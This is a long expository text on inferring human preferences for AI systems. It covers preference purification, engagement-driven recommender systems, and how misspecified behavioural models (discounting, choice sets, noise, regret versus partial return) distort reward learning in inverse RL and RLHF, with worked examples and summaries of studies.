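If manifest preferences are true preferences plus mistakes, an economist might try to subtract the mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this method in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They call it preference purification, after a phrase used by the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

One of their examples is a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for how a doctor should choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave contradictory answers to a survey about hypothetical gambles with their health. The doctor fits a model in which the patient gives extra weight to losses and distorts probabilities. The doctor then sets both effects to zero, keeps the patient's estimated values for each state of health, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility. This is much like what the analyst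 did, with a single number, after attributing the choice of 50 dollars now to present bias.

It is hard to say which part of the behaviour is the mistake. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups faced the same outcomes, so the wording of the offer probably shouldn't matter this much. But the gap doesn't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

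The Allais paradox raises a similar problem. In the version that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed, people make two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

In both rows, the riskier option lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point, in return for a 10 percent chance of the larger prize. Many people take the safer option in the first row and the riskier one in the second, which violates expected utility theory. The doctor's method would treat this as a mistake about probabilities. Infante and colleagues object that people in these experiments have just been told the probabilities and would repeat them correctly if asked. They behave as if they had misjudged the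 odds, but it doesn't follow that they did.

Their more general objection uses the example of Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. In *Nudge*, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler suggest that a cafeteria should serve the preferences people would have with complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. So Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but otherwise has the same feelings as Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But unless there is a correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, his reasoning may not rank the two foods, and he could take whichever caught his eye without making an error in reasoning. In that case, there is no hidden preference for the cafeteria to find. Assuming that there must be one means picturing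 Joe as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and psychologists have no evidence of such an agent.

This does not rule out every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that a household paying more than it needs to for the same electricity has probably made a mistake, because the options can be ranked objectively by price. They also accept the doctor's method as a way of tidying inconsistent data when somebody has to make a decision, provided the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends more of the method. It argues that purification needs no inner agent with flawless reasoning, because it can rely on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. But fit may not be enough. In the mug example, someone could make the two conflicting prices consistent by changing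 either one.

### When engagement and welfare diverge

This argument applies in practice to recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites. These systems usually learn from engagement, such as clicks and time spent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan ask what happens if a platform's designers want only to make users happy but assume that people stay because they are enjoying themselves.

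Their model divides the user into two selves. After each item in the feed, an impulsive self wants one more with probability p, and if it does, the user carries on automatically. Otherwise a reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item, stays interested after each one with probability q, and gives up a value W from other activities for every item the user watches. Once it loses interest it gains nothing more, but it can't leave until the impulsive self lets go. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

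session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the rest. Taking v as 1.6 and W as 1 gives these results:

| Feed | q | p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
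| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of eight items, but one is the best for the user and the other is worth nothing to them. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop watching, engagement rises until the user abruptly stops visiting, as in the last row.

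Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement leaves the user close to the best result if no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. But it can fail even users who have no impulsive self, because a long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching for longer than a short video that would have taught them the same thing. These results are theoretical, with no data on real users. They also depend on the assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, so they can't be evidence for it.

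Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied real users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

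Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. But the participants liked that feed's tweets only slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers were spread.) The feed's tweets also sounded angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17.

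So time spent did not match stated wishes, though the mismatch was clear only for political tweets. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated every tweet, whereas ordinary users scroll past many. The study also measured only one moment, so it can't show whether the effects last.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. This was an exploratory analysis with only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a larger pool might give a different result. Still, it suggests that people's considered answers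 can be partisan too. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the one less hostile towards opponents, a rule the participants hadn't asked for, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

### The reasons behind a preference

A more radical proposal is to stop treating any preferences as the final target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking of two options omits those reasons. A system that doesn't know why someone prefers A to B has little basis for predicting what they would endorse in a new situation.

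Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that landowners controlled the air above their land without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. Limiting the old right probably did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. Someone who knew that people preferred land rights to extend upwards, but not what those rights were for, could not have worked this out.

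People may also have no complete ranking of their options for a model to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They propose modelling such decisions in three stages, in which the person judges the options by each value separately, tries to weigh the values against one another, and then acts. The person may be unable to weigh the values but still have to choose a country. A standard preference-learning model would treat that choice as evidence of a preference the person never formed.

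A reward function can fail to capture someone's preferences even when they are clear. One that scores each step separately can't represent the value of keeping a promise unless the description of the present situation includes the promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate them. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) applies this to hospitals, where nurses may emphasise holistic care and doctors accurate diagnosis. Pooling their preferences could hide this difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda and do not claim a decisive argument for any single part. Role-based standards would still need checking against people, since someone has to find out what those affected agreed to and whether the system's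 help is useful.

### Second thoughts are behaviour too

Researchers who want to test preference models against conduct can accept nearly all of this evidence. Survey answers and closed accounts are behaviour too, so Milli and colleagues compared one kind of behaviour with another. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the platform goes wrong because it looks only at session length. If it asks users how many items they meant to watch, and they say five when they watched eight, it can work out that p is 0.75. It can also count the people who stop visiting, because the reflective self makes that decision. (Regret would be a poor target by itself, since people who never visit have none.)

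Harsanyi's definition also makes predictions. If the smoker's true preference is not to smoke, then learning the real risk should change what she says, and perhaps what she does. Savage at first made the usual choices in the Allais paradox. He then rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that 89 paid the same whichever option he took. He changed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Researchers can study whether other people do the same, so a theory of what people would endorse on reflection still needs data on how they respond when they reflect.

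The rejoinder is that the data don't show which reflections to trust. Savage could have restored consistency by changing his first choice instead. Hausman suggested that if Joe deeply regrets eating sugary food, he must care more about his health and appearance than about sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self may not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when he gives it.

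Careful measurement does not remove the problem. People sometimes choose one of two options but put a higher price on the other, and neither question is obviously the biased one. Longer thought may not help either. Li cites Sen's observation that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, and someone who has learned to expect little may endorse those low expectations however long they reflect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation. This rule is sensible, but it is a normative assumption, and according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, assumptions of this kind cannot be derived from behaviour.

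The rejoinder seems right, but most of the work is still empirical. A designer could decide that a machine should serve the judgement a person makes a day later, with accurate information about the risks, and then test predictions of that judgement on new people. The tests cannot show that a judgement made a day later deserves more authority than one made at the counter. Often this won't matter, because people want the cheaper electricity in every context. Where their judgements conflict, as Joe's do, a machine could leave the choice to him. Infante and colleagues favour looking for standards that respect people's choices without claiming to know the preferences behind them. The doctor can't leave the choice to the unconscious patient and has to decide which of the patient's conflicting answers to follow.

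## How much harm a wrong behavioural model does

Suppose the person from the earlier example faces the same choice ten times, between 50 dollars now and 60 next week, and takes the 50 seven times. The 60 is really worth 60 to this person and the 50 is worth 50, but they multiply the value of anything delayed by 0.7. They also choose noisily, with β at 0.1, which makes seven the likeliest count. A learner knows β and gives even odds to two possibilities: the true values, and the same two values swapped. Its conclusion depends on the factor that its designer assumed:

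| Factor assumed for anything delayed | Belief that the 60 is worth more, after ten choices |
|---|---|
| 1 (no present bias) | 2% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 67% |
| 0.7 (correct) | 90% |

More choices at the same rate would push the last two rows towards 100 percent and the first two towards zero. A designer who guesses 0.8 just needs more data, but one who guesses 0.9 becomes more confident of the wrong answer with more data.

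There would be little need to test behavioural models against people if most errors in the models were like the guess of 0.8, but even careful testing might not be enough if tiny errors could reverse the conclusion. Researchers have proved results of both kinds, under different assumptions.

### Errors that leave the reward intact

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Let f be the model that the learner assumes, g the rule that the person actually follows, and R\* the person's reward function. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward function R′ that would explain it:

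f(R′) = g(R\*)

The model f is robust to g if every R′ that solves this equation is equivalent to R\*. To be robust, f must also pass this test when it is correct, and the person must never do anything that f rules out. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires both reward functions to make the same policies optimal. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine can't carry out the best plan and must choose among the others.

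They apply both standards to the three usual models: optimality, the Boltzmann rule and causal entropy maximisation. The last assumes that people maximise the expected sum of γᵗ(Rₜ + αH), where γ is the discount factor, H measures how random their choices are, and α sets how much they value that randomness.

| Model assumed | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
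|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α only |

A wrong β is harmless because doubling β and halving every reward predicts the same behaviour, and halving every reward doesn't change the ranking.

A learner that ignores careless answers can meet the weaker standard and fail the stricter one. Suppose a rater compares A and B each with C, and values A at 4, B at 1.8 and C at 0. The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model but answers at random a tenth of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. A learner whose model leaves out the random answers will infer values of about 2.6 for A and 1.5 for B. It correctly concludes that A is best. But the rater prefers an even chance of A or C, worth 2, to B for certain, worth 1.8. The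 learner values these at about 1.3 and 1.5, so it gets their order wrong.

The person with the 50 dollars fails even the weaker standard, because they choose the worse option most of the time. Any bias strong enough to make people do this can mislead a learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule, however much data the learner has.

### When a tiny error is enough

These standards treat a slightly wrong reward function like one that is completely backwards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between reward functions:

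d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The function s removes the parts of a reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies, then rescales the rest to length 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank policies identically and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the distance is small, a machine that maximises one reward function can't lose much as measured by the other.

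A model f is ε-robust to g if f(R₁) = g(R₂) guarantees that d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε, with side conditions like the earlier ones. For the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, Skalse and Abate proved that this holds exactly when g = f∘t, where t is a change to the reward function that never moves it by more than ε. So the error is tolerable only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts someone with slightly different rewards would.

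Few errors are like that. If the learner assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the person's, no standard model is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

Their explanation uses three places, such as a home, a bakery and an office. A person can walk from home straight to the office or go by way of the bakery. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 per step and the true factor is 0.9. Any reward function can be changed by adding 95 to the reward for walking from home to the bakery and subtracting 100 from the reward for walking from the bakery to the office. At a factor of 0.95, the value of the bakery route changes by 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0, so no behaviour could help this learner tell the old reward function from the new one. At 0.9, the change is 95 − 90 = 5. A person who preferred the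 direct route by less than 5 under the old reward function would prefer the bakery route under the new one.

A more accurate guess doesn't solve the problem. If the learner assumed 0.901, adding 4,505 and subtracting 5,000 would have the same effect.

The error does no harm as long as the machine plans with the same wrong discount factor in the same town. The errors in its reward function and discount factor cancel out, so it still finds the route that the person takes most often. The error does harm when somebody corrects the discount factor, or uses the learned rewards in a place that works differently. In the second case, even a correct behavioural model can't guarantee good results, as Skalse and Abate showed in their earlier paper.

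Skalse and Abate proved a similar theorem about what happens after each action. Suppose a person moves on a slippery grid, where pressing "right" moves them right, up and right, or down and right with equal chance. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the opposite rewards, and straight moves up and down have none, the two reward functions predict the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If the floor is dry and the person doesn't slip, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left.

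Their broadest theorem concerns small changes in behaviour. It shows that whenever a model's predictions vary smoothly with the reward, there are two opposed reward functions that produce almost identical behaviour. The simplest case is someone who hardly cares whether they get A or B. If A is better by 0.02, they choose it 50.5 percent of the time, and if it is worse by 0.02, they choose it 49.5 percent of the time. This person loses little if the machine gets their preference wrong, but someone who cares a great deal and chooses very noisily behaves in the same way and would lose much more.

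These are all worst-case results, because one pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. Few people would gain 4,505 by reaching a bakery and lose 5,000 by leaving it. If the designer can rule out rewards above 100 in size, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor changes the value of the bakery route by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the designer has to be sure that the restriction still allows the true one.

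### When the harm stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a more hopeful result under restrictions of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward function by a list of numbers θ and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over the person's actual choices and is zero if the model is exactly right.

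Hong and colleagues first give a negative result for tasks where actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any record of actions, a person could behave as closely to the model as one likes in every situation, with every recorded action being their most likely one, and still lead the learner to a squared error of more than half the largest possible. In their example, actions run from 0 to 1, and a preference parameter θ near 1 favours high actions. The learner sees the single action 1 and infers a θ near 1. The person's θ is actually close to 0, but they greatly overvalue a tiny range of actions around 1. Because the range is so narrow, the model is still almost exactly right about how the person behaves. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely, because the bias has to fall on precisely the recorded actions.

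The good news requires two assumptions. One is that a single θ fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity: as θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, both for the model and for the person. Then, on average over possible records:

E‖θ′ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between person and model)

Here θ′ is the value the learner infers and θ\* is the true value. Halving the divergence halves the bound, but the bound is on the squared error, so the designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to be sure of halving the error.

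Log-concavity is hard to judge by intuition. Hong and colleagues explain it as a rule that if raising θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. But they give a simple navigation task that breaks this rule, in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

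The careless rater, who answers at random a tenth of the time, also breaks the assumption, because the curve bends the wrong way for any option that is worse than its rival by more than about 1.5. That learner still identified the best option, so breaking the assumption doesn't have to lead to a large error. But a designer can't rely on the bound when people make this very ordinary kind of mistake.

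For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself:

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R_max × |γ′ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ\*))

R_max is the largest reward allowed, γ′ is the assumed factor and γ\* is the person's. The result is consistent with the theorem about the bakery because that theorem needs rewards of unlimited size. But the bound can be so loose that it rules out almost nothing. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it comes to 500.

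So the experiments matter more than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated people in three small grids with a goal worth 3, a safer stopping point worth 1, and lava to avoid. Three in ten moves went astray. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to the future. The researchers also simulated pilots in the game Lunar Lander who misjudged the strength of their engines or were still learning to fly. In all of these tests, the error in the reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and the researchers found no sudden jumps.

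Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, where θ was the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers fitted a policy that imitated the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner a series of models, each a mixture of near-perfect play and this policy. The learner located the pad more accurately as the fitted policy's share of the mixture increased.

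This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the learner had only one number to infer. Mixing in the correct answer also improves a model more smoothly than a designer could, since a designer has to guess which bias to add and may guess wrong. Skalse and Abate also object to the theory, because many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and two reward functions with similar numbers can still rank policies in opposite orders.

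### Being wrong about the options

A designer who correctly models how people choose can still be wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot whose model includes the cheaper, larger packet among the options considered will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

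Freedman and colleagues simulated this with routes across four grids containing patches of lava. The simulated person chose the best of the routes available to them, and the learner applied the Boltzmann rule to a different set of routes. The table gives the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the person's real options, over 24 runs of each kind. In the table, "best route" means the best of the routes that either the person or the learner considered.

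| Could the person take the best route? | The learner's mistake | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's routes | 0.04 | Not given |
| Yes | Adds routes the person didn't have | −0.04 | Not given |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | Adds routes the person didn't have | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Both | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes made no difference to what the machine did. When the person could take the best route, mistakes sometimes helped by making the machine more confident of the truth. Freedman and colleagues proved that the gains and losses cancel on average if the person would choose the same route from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order.

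The last row is different because the learner can infer the exact opposite of what the person wants. Suppose the person can choose only between two terrible routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner's model leaves out the other terrible route and wrongly includes several shorter, safer ones. The chosen route is the worst option in that model, so the learner infers that the person prefers lava and longer routes.

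Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that a person considered too many options. The average results support this, but it wouldn't have helped in the peanut example, where the robot wrongly assumed that the shopper had noticed an option. It also failed in their most realistic simulation, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The learner assumed that the person had also considered stopping elsewhere, and the loss was 0.67. The other runs drew the sets of routes at random, so they can't show how often each kind of mistake happens with real people.

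### What biased people can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They started from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, averaged over what might happen. They then changed one part of the equation at a time to represent different biases. For example, lowering the discount factor gives a short-sighted person, and raising the probability of good outcomes gives an optimist.

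Chan and colleagues simulated the biased people, since nobody can observe a real person's true rewards. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner knew exactly which bias the person had. The researchers scored the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so a learner that gave every candidate equal probability would score 4.16 and one that was certain of the truth would score 0. With enough data, the learner did better with a biased person than with a rational one at some setting of every kind of bias except a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Optimists were the most informative, followed by people who thought events were more random than they were.

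In one of their examples, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, because passing wouldn't be worth it. A short-sighted driver starts to pass if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals their preference.

This works only if the learner has the right model. Chan and colleagues also found that treating a biased person as rational but noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour. The same happened in the ten choices about money, where the learner that assumed no present bias went from even odds to 2 percent. However, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed only noise, much as a guess of 0.8 did better than a guess of 1.

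### Mistaking advantage for reward

RLHF may already contain a large error of this sort that does little damage. The usual formula assumes that raters compare segments by partial return. If they really compare them by regret, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that the learner ends up with something other than a reward function. It learns the optimal advantage:

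A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This is the regret of a single step with the sign reversed, so it is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for any worse one.

Knox and colleagues proved that a machine can use the exact optimal advantage as its reward and still find the right policies. The reward at any step is at most zero, so the highest possible total is zero, which the machine gets by always taking a best action. The discount factor doesn't matter, because the best possible future total is zero at any discount.

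In the earlier gamble between a safe 0 and an even chance of r_win or −10, the risky action has an advantage of 0 and the safe action has an advantage of −0.5 if r_win is 11. These values swap if r_win is 9. A learner that wrongly assumes partial return when raters judge by regret therefore chooses correctly in both cases, whereas a learner that made the opposite mistake could not tell them apart.

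A real learner only approximates the advantage, and its errors can do harm. The walker, for example, loses 1 point per step until reaching a goal, so a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Comparing segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step, so the learned values could all be too high by 1.5. A step towards the goal would then earn 1.5 and a step away would earn −0.5. A machine that maximises its total would pace back and forth forever, gaining 1 on each round trip. Knox and colleagues find that the harm depends on loops like this one. A machine can avoid them by taking the action with the highest learned value at each step, without adding up future values. The researchers recommend this method anyway because it is simpler.

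They argue that fine-tuning language models with RLHF already does something similar by accident, because it treats each reply as a separate task and ignores what comes after. This could help explain why the partial-return formula works well in practice even if it describes raters poorly.

However, the advantage depends on the circumstances in which people gave their answers. Suppose r_win is 11 and the chance of winning drops from 50 to 30 percent. The risky action is now worth −3.7 on average, but the learned values still rank it higher. A machine that had learned the rewards could work out that it should switch to the safe action.

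### Which assumptions to check first

The overall noise level should worry a designer least, provided that it is the same everywhere. If a person is careful about medicines and ten times noisier about snacks, a learner that uses the careful β for both will infer a difference in value of 0.2 between two snacks when the true difference is 2. It will then give up snacks too readily for small gains elsewhere. It is therefore more useful to check whether β varies between situations, or between people whose answers the designer pools, than to estimate its average precisely.

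Assumptions about what the person could do, and what they knew about their options, should be among the first to be tested. Mistakes in them caused the largest losses in the simulations and could reverse the inferred reward. These assumptions are also among the easiest to check, since an experimenter can often ask a shopper, for example, which packets they saw. Whether someone was doing a task or trying to teach it is a similar kind of fact.

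It makes sense to find out which systematic biases people have before measuring them exactly. Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from simply including the right kind of bias in the model. But a bias's strength matters when it determines which option people choose most often. In the money example, guesses of 0.8 and 0.9 led to opposite conclusions in the long run, so a designer would need an estimate accurate enough to distinguish between those values.

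Weaker assumptions can be enough if the machine needs to identify only the best action, not rank the rest, as in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). The weaker standard in Skalse and Abate's theorem requires only that people take the best action most often, which is much easier to test than the exact rates at which they take each action.

How much checking a designer needs to do also depends on how the machine will use the rewards. If it will only repeat the task people demonstrated, errors in the discount factor can cancel out, and mistaking advantage for reward may do no harm. But the designer needs evidence about how people discount the future, how they think the world works, and whether raters are judging decisions or outcomes if the machine will act in new circumstances.

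## Do people choose as the standard models say?

The proofs about partial return and regret concern imaginary raters who follow one model or the other exactly. In the same 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues also asked real people to compare segments of behaviour to see which model predicted their answers better.

The subjects were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. They learned a delivery game much like the driving game described earlier, in which a van moves one cell at a time around a ten-by-ten grid. The rewards for moves, coins, the destination and hitting a sheep are the same as in that game, except that a move on brick takes away 2. There are also roadblocks, which take away 1. Subjects were told these amounts in dollars and that the goal was the best financial outcome for the van. They practised on several small maps, then drove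 twice on the map used in the experiment.

Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues left out the "can't tell" answers and removed anyone who scored poorly on questions about the task or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

### Partial return against regret

The scale of the rewards is arbitrary, so Knox and colleagues fitted one scaling number for each model. They fitted it on nine tenths of the answers, scored the model on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had scored it on every tenth. The scores are cross-entropy losses, so lower is better. For easier reading, the last column describes a forecaster with about the same loss, who picks a favourite segment in every pair, always gives it the same probability of winning, and is right exactly that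 often.

| Model | Loss on new answers | A forecaster with about the same loss is right |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% of the time |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 69% of the time |
| Regret | 0.57 | 74% of the time |

The regret model's loss was 0.12 lower than a coin flip's, and the partial return model's was 0.07 lower. Neither model could have reached a loss of zero, partly because an answer of "same" counted as half a vote for each segment, and no model can get a loss below 0.69 on such an answer. The losses alone don't show how much better a third model could do.

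Partial return ignores where a segment starts and ends, which seems to be why it did worse. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that is speeding towards a brick wall but has lost nothing yet. Another car has just avoided a crash but lost a little by scraping the wall, so the first car has the higher partial return. To see whether people consider where segments start and end, Knox and colleagues looked at pairs in which the partial returns always differed by the same amount. In these pairs, people tended to prefer the segment that did more to improve the van's position, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

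This is good evidence that partial return does not describe these subjects. It is weaker evidence for regret, because every move in the game did what the driver intended, so the experiment couldn't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes. In particular, it did not test the regret model's strangest prediction, that people would rather see someone take a good gamble and lose than see them decline it.

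The training may also have helped the regret model. Subjects had just practised whole trips, with the total in dollars as the goal, so they had reason to think about what would happen after each segment ended. Someone who sees two short clips without this preparation might not do so. But Knox and colleagues chose a task in which bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to find. That should put the regret model at a disadvantage, because it assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

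### What the better model gained

Predicting answers is only a means to learning a reward function, so Knox and colleagues also used each model to learn one from the human answers. They found the best way to drive according to each learned reward function, then scored that driving by the real rewards, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. They called any score above 0.9 near-optimal. They split the answers into equal-sized groups and varied the group size to see how much data each model needed.

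With groups of about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With groups of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. So in this task, a designer who assumed the worse model mostly just needed more answers.

However, Knox and colleagues chose the pairs in two stages, and used the second only to improve the results for partial return. With the first stage alone, partial return led to worse driving than moving at random. It also needed a stopgap because adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the answers it predicts. Without the stopgap, it performed catastrophically in games of this kind, with both human and simulated answers.

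Knox and colleagues also ran simulations on 100 random maps in which each model learned from answers it had generated itself, so both models were exactly right about their raters. The regret model still reached near-optimal driving more often, whatever the number of answers, because answers based on regret give the learner more information. Its faster learning is therefore not further evidence that people judge by regret. The evidence about people comes from the losses in the table and from the pairs with matched partial returns.

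### What raters think the machine can do

The regret model assumes that raters judge an action as if everything afterwards will go as well as possible. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, proposed that raters instead consider what they think the machine will actually do. Let b be the policy that the rater expects the machine to follow. The advantage Aᵇ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then following b, minus the value of following b from the start. Leaving out discounting and the noise parameter:

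P(prefer σ₁ to σ₂) = logistic(Σ Aᵇ over σ₁ − Σ Aᵇ over σ₂)

If the rater expects perfect behaviour, this is the regret model. Otherwise the two models can disagree. Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one leads to a second decision in which the right choice wins 10 and the wrong choice loses 10. A rater who thinks the machine will choose correctly nine times out of ten values the risky action at 8 and prefers it. A rater who thinks the machine will choose correctly four times out of ten values the risky action at −2 and prefers the safe one, even though both raters want the same things.

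To find out whether beliefs affect real answers, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people through Prolific, another website for online studies, and showed them videos of a simulated self-driving car. They first assigned each person at random to one of three groups. One group watched an introductory video in which the car obeyed the traffic laws and overtook a slower car, another watched one in which it drifted across lanes and crashed, and the third saw no introductory video.

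Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same route for the same length of time. One video showed a faster option that needed more skill, such as overtaking a slow car, and the other a more cautious one, such as staying behind it. If people judged only what happened in these paired videos, the introductory video should have made no difference.

The introductory video made a small difference. Dandekar and colleagues kept the 146 people who passed two attention checks, then randomly removed a few to get 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers the person felt extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the car drive well did (p = 0.015, corrected for multiple comparisons). In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the one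 who saw the crash would give the more cautious answers about 66 percent of the time, ignoring ties. The group without an introductory video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

The result shows that something other than the behaviour being compared can change people's answers, but it is less certain that this was their beliefs about the car. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants for written comments after the introductory videos and had the language model GPT-4 rate the comments. People who had seen the crash wrote more negatively about the car's abilities. But the crash video might also have made them care more about safety in general, which would have changed their reward function as well as their beliefs. We can't tell from a preference for cautious driving whether both changed or only the beliefs did.

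The instructions also encouraged people to think about the car's abilities, which raters in an ordinary labelling job might do less. Dandekar and colleagues told all participants that their answers would improve the car, so that they would think about how it might behave in future. The two groups with introductory videos also had to say which skills the car should learn. Knox and colleagues had compared how well the regret and partial return models predict answers, but Dandekar and colleagues could not do the same for the belief and regret models because nobody taught their participants a reward function.

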